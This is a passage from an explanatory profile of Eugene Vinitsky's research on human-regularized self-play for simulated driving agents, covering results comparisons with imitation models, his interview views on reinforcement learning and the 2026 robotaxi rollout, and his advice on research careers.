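The second step is self-play with PPO. An agent earns 1 point for getting within 2 meters of its goal, loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and otherwise gets nothing. Training adjusts the network to lower this total:

*loss* = *L*policy + 2 × *L*value − 0.001 × *H* + *λ* × *D*(*τ* ‖ *π*)

*L*policy is PPO's usual term, which favors actions that turned out better than expected. *L*value is the error in the network's predictions of future reward, which set that expectation. *H* measures how random the policy's choices are, and subtracting it slightly encourages the agent to keep trying different actions.

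The last term is the spice. Here *τ* is the anchor, which stays fixed, and *π* is the policy in training. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

*D*(*τ* ‖ *π*) = sum over all actions *a* of *τ*(*a*) × ln[*τ*(*a*) / *π*(*a*)]

Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2 at some junction. If the policy has the same probabilities, *D* is zero. If it has them reversed, *D* is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼, or about 0.83. The weight *λ* is 0.075, so the penalty is about 0.06. Setting *λ* to zero gives plain self-play.

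The training program calculates this penalty in the situations the agent reaches, not only in those the human drivers recorded. The penalty therefore still pushes an agent in an unusual situation toward what the anchor would do there. It is weak enough for the reward to override it, so the policy can learn to drive well even though the anchor drives so badly.

### What 30 minutes bought

The main test used 10,000 recorded scenes that the agents had not trained on. The policy drove one car while the other road users replayed their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving toward it. The researchers compared the policy with plain self-play and with SMART, an imitation model that predicts each movement from the earlier ones, somewhat as a language model predicts text. Realism is the score from Waymo's simulated-agents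 challenge.

| Driver | Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

When SMART was also limited to 30 minutes of data, its at-fault collision rate was 11 times that of spiced self-play. The full SMART model drove most like a person by Waymo's measure but still crashed more than twice as often as spiced self-play, so matching human movements closely does not ensure safe driving. Its collision rate was especially high, at 6%, when it drove among copies of itself.

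The spiced agents' remaining crashes were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in speed at each impact, which predicts injury. It exceeded 15 miles an hour in 23.3% of the plain agents' at-fault collisions and 2.0% of the spiced agents', or roughly 50 crashes versus one.

Much of the difference seems to come from how long the agents take to reach their goals. PPO discounts later rewards, here by 1% per step, which unintentionally gives plain self-play agents an incentive to rush. They finished in 38 steps on average, when a goal is still worth 0.68 points. The anchor partly offsets this incentive. The spiced agents took 64 steps, when a goal is worth 0.53 points, and they followed at greater distances, cut in less and yielded at intersections.

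However, the anchor raised the rate of off-road events from 0.6% with plain self-play to 1.4%. Counting both off-road events and at-fault collisions, the rate was 2.1% with the anchor and 2.7% without it, a much smaller improvement than the collision figures alone suggest. Some of this increase in off-road events may come from spiced agents copying human drivers who touched the edge of the road as marked on the map. When the researchers replayed the original drivers' movements in the simulator, 0.8% of the cars went off the road, and 1.2% did after the simulator rounded the movements to its fixed set of actions.

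The "30 minutes" counts only the demonstrations that the anchor was trained to imitate. Self-play used roads, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, about 125 hours of traffic. When the researchers cut that to 10 scenes and kept the same anchor, at-fault collisions rose to 14%. The method therefore depends on having many maps and starting positions, though these are easier to collect than good demonstrations, as Cornelisse and colleagues say.

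### Recordings that cannot react

The larger doubt is about the recorded drivers. As in Nocturne, they could not react to the policy, and some cut into its lane so abruptly that it had almost no way to avoid them. One of the lab's own experiments shows that a policy can do very well on the replay test partly by fitting itself to traffic that never responds. Agents trained only against recordings had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% when tested against recordings, better than spiced self-play, but 0.8% to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves.

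The researchers also tested the agents on the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed other road users' paths most often. The spiced agents' at-fault rate rose to 2.6%, compared with 4.9% for plain self-play and 2.7% for the full SMART model. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their agents beat both by the same margins as before, but the difference from SMART is only 0.1 percentage points.

Cornelisse and colleagues also ran the same 200 scenes with the recordings replaced by cars that follow a standard formula and, unlike the recordings, react to the car ahead. Spiced self-play caused collisions in 2.8% of these runs and plain self-play in 3.8%. The anchor still seems to help, but less than in the replay test, and part of the difference could be chance because each figure is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points. Neither test involved a person, and they call it an open question how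 far the results would carry over to real roads. To make the agents more robust, they suggest blinding some of them, as Gigaflow did, and occasionally putting the anchor in control of another car during training.

### A larger anchor

SPACeR, a system from Chang and colleagues, came out of the self-driving company Applied Intuition. Vinitsky was not an author, but Kevin Joseph, who worked on both the reliable-drivers and spiced papers, was. The system gives self-play a much stronger guide, a large imitation model trained on Waymo's recordings. This model receives the whole scene and everyone's past movements, while the small policy it guides receives only its current surroundings.

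Chang and colleagues ran their own version of HR-PPO for comparison. Realism scores were 0.710 for plain self-play, 0.716 for HR-PPO and 0.741 for SPACeR. The best imitation model scored higher, at 0.766, but SPACeR's policy was about 50 times smaller. It also simulated roughly 212 scenes a second, compared with 22.5 for imitation models. Smaller, faster policies matter to a company that wants to test its software in millions of simulated encounters.

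SPACeR rewards the agent for actions to which the anchor assigns high probability, and it also applies a KL penalty for diverging from the anchor. Nearly all the gain in realism came from the penalty. Adding only the reward for likely actions to the ordinary rewards left realism at about the level of plain self-play, while adding only the penalty raised it from 0.70 to 0.73. This supports the central choice in HR-PPO and spiced self-play, which rely on a KL penalty alone.

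The two groups' results are harder to reconcile on what makes a good anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues found that adding human data beyond 30 minutes did not improve realism, and suspected that the quality of their anchor was limiting the agents. Chang and colleagues found that quality hardly mattered, since an anchor with a realism score of only 0.636 still produced agents that scored 0.732. The information an anchor receives may matter more than how well it drives, because Chang and colleagues' version of HR-PPO, whose anchor was limited to the agent's own view, gained very little. But the lab's spiced agents gained 0.045 with an anchor limited in the same way, perhaps because they trained for 20 billion steps rather than 1 billion.

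### Adapting to strangers, and a game of hidden pieces

Any fixed anchor is also limited because human conventions vary. A driver who has learned when people yield in one city may misjudge them in another. Google DeepMind has given Vinitsky a grant to work on this problem with its scientist Edward Hughes, in a project titled "Adapting to Partners Quickly and Safely in Unforeseen Situations." According to NYU Tandon's profile of Vinitsky, the researchers plan to train agents with many kinds of synthetic partner so that the agents learn how to learn about a new one, an approach called meta-learning. An agent would begin as cautiously as possible and become less cautious as it learned how the people around it behave. The announcement, which reports no results, says the team will also test the agents in simulations with human participants.

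Cornelisse, the lead author on the lab's human-regularization papers, gets part of her funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. Driving fits that subject because two strangers who meet at a narrow gap both want to get through and only have to agree on who goes first.

Vinitsky has also worked on games in which players have opposing goals. In 2025, Samuel Sokota, Vinitsky and three others wrote a paper on a superhuman program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of their pieces from the other. They combined self-play with search during the game, which fits the lab's stated interest in scaling up search for multi-agent learning. Good play in Stratego means winning, as it does in Go and chess, so the program doesn't need to be anchored to human play.

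## What does Vinitsky say about reinforcement learning, self-driving cars and research careers?

Vinitsky explained the thinking behind this research in the March 2025 Interconnects interview with Nathan Lambert, and made several forecasts that can be checked against the events of 2026. Vinitsky gives career advice in the same interview, in slides for students and in a guide to emailing strangers. Vinitsky takes no position on AI risk, alignment, regulation or governance in any of these sources.

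### Where reinforcement learning should work

Vinitsky expects RL to "eat almost everything that can be simulated" if the simulator is fast and the sim-to-real gap is small. Legged robots meet both conditions. One GPU can simulate about 2,000 humanoids at once, and researchers have used simulation to train four-legged robots to make movements that nobody had managed to design by other means. Vinitsky thinks the same approach will get a humanoid to follow any path its designers choose. Choosing the path is harder, because somebody has to decide, for example, how gently the robot should move.

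The simulator has to be fast because RL explores inefficiently. An agent finds good behavior largely by chance, so it needs a huge number of attempts. Vinitsky would like that number to fall, but says researchers who accept it can do remarkable things. Vinitsky also says that every training run succeeded at Gigaflow's scale.

This is also why Vinitsky prioritizes the number of samples, or steps of experience, over the size of the network. The network chooses an action at every step, and a larger network takes longer. At a million steps a second, a trillion steps take about 12 days. If a larger network cut the speed to a tenth, the same run would take almost four months. The trade-off makes sense for driving, where a network with a few million parameters can handle a short list of positions and speeds. It makes less sense for tasks that need broad knowledge, such as writing, where the leading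 models are thousands of times larger.

Science is a harder case because many of its simulators are slow. Vinitsky says that a single simulation of a fusion reactor can take months, which rules out learning from a trillion attempts. Lambert raised DeepMind's work on controlling fusion with RL as a possible counterexample. Vinitsky had not read that paper closely but suspected that it used a different simulator that needed less precision. Automated laboratories could one day replace slow simulators in materials research, but Vinitsky says that for now they would struggle to measure each new material's properties correctly.

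As RL spreads, Vinitsky expects task design to become the bottleneck, because a person has to write a reward function for every task. Vinitsky advised a project that uses a language model to do part of this work. To make a simulated robot jump like a human, the model writes several reward functions, and the researchers train an agent on each. A person ranks the results, and the model uses the ranking to write a better set. The first robots always hopped on one leg, but later ones pushed off with both and flailed less. The process takes about 50 human judgments, far fewer than learning a reward function from scratch.

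### Proofs in Lean

Vinitsky also expected AI agents to do well at writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Checking is slow, which makes training expensive, but there is no sim-to-real gap because a proof that Lean accepts during training is just as valid outside it.

The forecast has held up, and AI systems were writing proofs in Lean in 2026. That success doesn't show how much RL contributed, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing before any RL begins.

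The interview does suggest why that earlier learning would help. Vinitsky says that RL works with about 500 possible actions but that "all bets are off" at 5 million. A line of a proof can be almost any string of symbols, so an agent choosing at random would hardly ever write a useful one. Vinitsky notes that language models narrow the choice to plausible actions.

Vinitsky expected RL to work on language models wherever a program can verify the answer. Lambert, who works on such training, agreed that the method is simple but said that progress is quick at first and then slows to small gains over a long time.

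### Language models that talk to themselves

Vinitsky is more doubtful when researchers say a language model that refines its own answers is doing self-play. In games such as Go, each improvement by one copy of the agent sets a new problem for the other, and both must learn to keep up. Vinitsky calls this a ratchet, and says self-play may be the only known way to build superhuman agents. A language model that refines its own answers has a fixed stock of knowledge, and Vinitsky suspects that the process mostly changes which of its possible answers it tends to give.

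The objection fits poorly with Vinitsky's own definition of self-play, which covers any agent that plays a copy of itself and so would seem to include two copies of a language model criticizing each other. The disagreement is really about how much the copies can gain, and Vinitsky admits to not knowing this research well. Lambert is a little more generous. He compares a model that checks its own work to a softer form of self-play, but doubts that it will bring the same kind of progress. Vinitsky is enthusiastic about language models that learn new tasks together, and was working on this at the time.

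Vinitsky also calls agents that can collaborate with people and with other AI agents a "very underrated area." Go has a best strategy that no opponent could beat, though nobody has found it. No such strategy exists for working with a human partner, because the right move depends on what that person expects. Vinitsky's interest in the area dates back to at least 2021, when the TalkRL episode featured papers including the DeepMind work on social norms and the study of PPO in cooperative games. The later DeepMind grant pays for research on the same problem.

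### Were companies wrong to drop reinforcement learning?

When Vinitsky and Lambert were applying for jobs around 2021, self-driving companies seemed the most welcoming employers for RL researchers. Vinitsky said that by 2025 almost all of them had turned to imitation learning and many had wound down their RL teams, perhaps mistakenly.

Self-driving car companies divide the work among four systems. A perception system finds the road and the other vehicles, a prediction system estimates where those vehicles will go, a planning system picks a path, and a control system follows it. Vinitsky thinks the Apple result shows that one network trained by RL could replace everything after perception.

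Many companies instead favor training a world model, a network that learns from recordings how traffic scenes unfold, and then having the car practice inside it. Vinitsky objects that the world model also has to simulate the other drivers. If it imitates them poorly, the car learns to handle unrealistic traffic, but a model that imitates them perfectly already contains a human-level driver, so the company hardly needs RL. Self-play avoids the problem by using copies of the driver being trained as the other drivers.

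To show how robust the Apple network is, Vinitsky said it crashes about once in a million miles in simulation, while people crash every 20,000 to 100,000 miles. By those figures, it would crash 10 to 50 times less often than people, a much wider gap than the Apple paper's figures give. Vinitsky acknowledged that human crash rates are hard to determine.

At least two companies have since worked on this kind of training. Xiaomi used self-play for the driving software it put in a small fleet, and Applied Intuition's researchers combined self-play with a large imitation model. Vinitsky's lab has also moved toward combining the two methods with spiced self-play. This work weakens the case for treating self-play and imitation as rivals, though it doesn't prove that the companies that chose imitation were wrong.

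Vinitsky suggested that a carmaker with good perception but no full self-driving team could train such a network in two or three days and start testing it on the road. The results would be "pretty okay," but the car should still have a safety driver ready to take over. The Apple network had driven only in simulation, and the cars in Vinitsky's earlier highway tests had the much simpler job of staying in their lane and following traffic. Once a network is on the road, the company can collect more experience, check the network's safety and improve it.

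### How fast would robotaxis spread?

Vinitsky loves riding in Waymo's driverless taxis but expected it to be "a long time" before such cars were in use at scale. One reason was cost, which Vinitsky thought might fall as wealthier customers bought rides first. The other was the time needed to verify that a car is safe in each new city. Vinitsky left Tesla out of the forecast.

Waymo has grown quickly since then. In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and by late October it operated in 15 US cities, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. On October 14 it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Two weeks later, Fred Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that it was enlarging five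 service areas within a week. Tesla has launched taxis without steering wheels in Texas, California and Florida, but in New York it was still testing with a person in the driver's seat, according to Khalifeh (2026) in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*

Vinitsky's two reasons for caution still apply. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though other businesses account for part of the loss. Safety problems have also interrupted service where Waymo was already established. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that California banned Waymo's cars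 from freeways in November after they entered work zones, and that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market.

Vinitsky did not mention politics, which has been an obstacle to robotaxis in New York. The governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis in February 2026, and the city let a pilot of eight Waymo cars expire on March 31, according to Zipper (2026) in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*. That summer, researchers at Hunter College claimed that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, then retracted the study after Waymo found serious flaws in it. Their revised version found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*), though Sam Schwartz, who leads the program, still saw problems.

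The forecast cannot be marked right or wrong because Vinitsky gave no date and did not define "at scale." Fifteen cities within 20 months of the interview is fast growth, but most of the country still has no service. Growth also appears uneven. Hubbard found that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April.

### Buses and subways first

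Vinitsky, who calls himself a public transit advocate, thinks cities would do better to fund buses and subways even if robotaxis become cheap, because transit is significantly more efficient there. He thinks self-driving cars make more sense where homes are too far apart for transit and people need a car.

Vinitsky doesn't spell out the efficiency argument, but another part of the interview helps explain it. A highway lane carries only about 2,000 vehicles an hour, whether or not a person is driving them. Robotaxis also travel without passengers. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, carrying a rider one mile takes almost two miles of driving. The share was 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests Waymo may have added cars faster than riders or sent cars to prepare new areas, so the share could fall again.

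### Advice on research careers

Vinitsky warns against doing a PhD for the salary. For a short time, a PhD in AI reliably led to very high pay, but Vinitsky calls this "a weird quirk of history" and a bad thing to plan around. Vinitsky thinks a PhD should be about five years of work so interesting that the student can't imagine doing anything better. It should also open up jobs that would otherwise be out of reach, such as running an industrial research team. Lambert agrees that students who chase the money are in a precarious position. Vinitsky concedes that this advice is easier to give from a faculty job.

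Vinitsky thinks RL is a good field for students who do choose research, because it has too few strong researchers. They don't have to start with language models, which are slow to train and can make it harder to show that an idea works. Many students could wait until the last year or two of the PhD to do a language-model project, to show employers that they can.

In *An Unsolicited Guide to Being A Researcher*, slides posted on the NYU lab's website in March 2026, Vinitsky says the most important rule is to change one thing in each experiment, because if a researcher changes two, nobody can tell which one made the difference. Xiaomi's test of self-play had this weakness. Vinitsky also advises making each experiment the smallest useful next step, with a clear way to measure the effect.

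Vinitsky also insists that students keep a research notebook, which takes an hour or two a week. For each experiment, the student writes down what it tested, why it seemed worth running and what happened. On Fridays, the student spends 15 minutes going over what they learned that week and what remains unresolved. Students forget more than they expect, and Vinitsky thinks those who can remember every experiment are running too few. The notebook also lets collaborators see how the project stands and gives a discouraged student some evidence of progress.

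Another rule is never to stay blocked. A student who gets stuck can ask for help, try another technique or work on something else for a while. Students should be just as careful not to keep collaborators waiting. Vinitsky doesn't mean that students should always be working, and asks them to speak up before they burn out.

Nobody can read everything, so in the slides Vinitsky recommends following a few trusted authors and skimming most other papers. He considers social media a poor source because it leads everyone to the same papers, which makes it hard to contribute anything original. He also cautions that many positive results in published papers will not hold up, and says finding out why can lead to interesting work.

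Vinitsky reports getting almost every good career opportunity from cold emails to researchers. About 25% now get a reply, up from about 10%, but a failed email does almost no harm because the recipient soon forgets it. The less established the sender, the more specific the message should be. A generic request for advice or a position has almost no chance, while a precise question about the recipient's paper suggests that few other people could answer it. The best emails also show that the sender has started thinking about a follow-up project, though Vinitsky considers it manipulative to propose one without intending to do it. Vinitsky also acknowledges that people with some names get more replies than others, and has no solution.

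Vinitsky's EMERGE Lab gets too many emails to promise replies. Its *Contact* page asks applicants to put "Ray Bradbury" in the subject line and says that Vinitsky looks above all for evidence of serious motivation.
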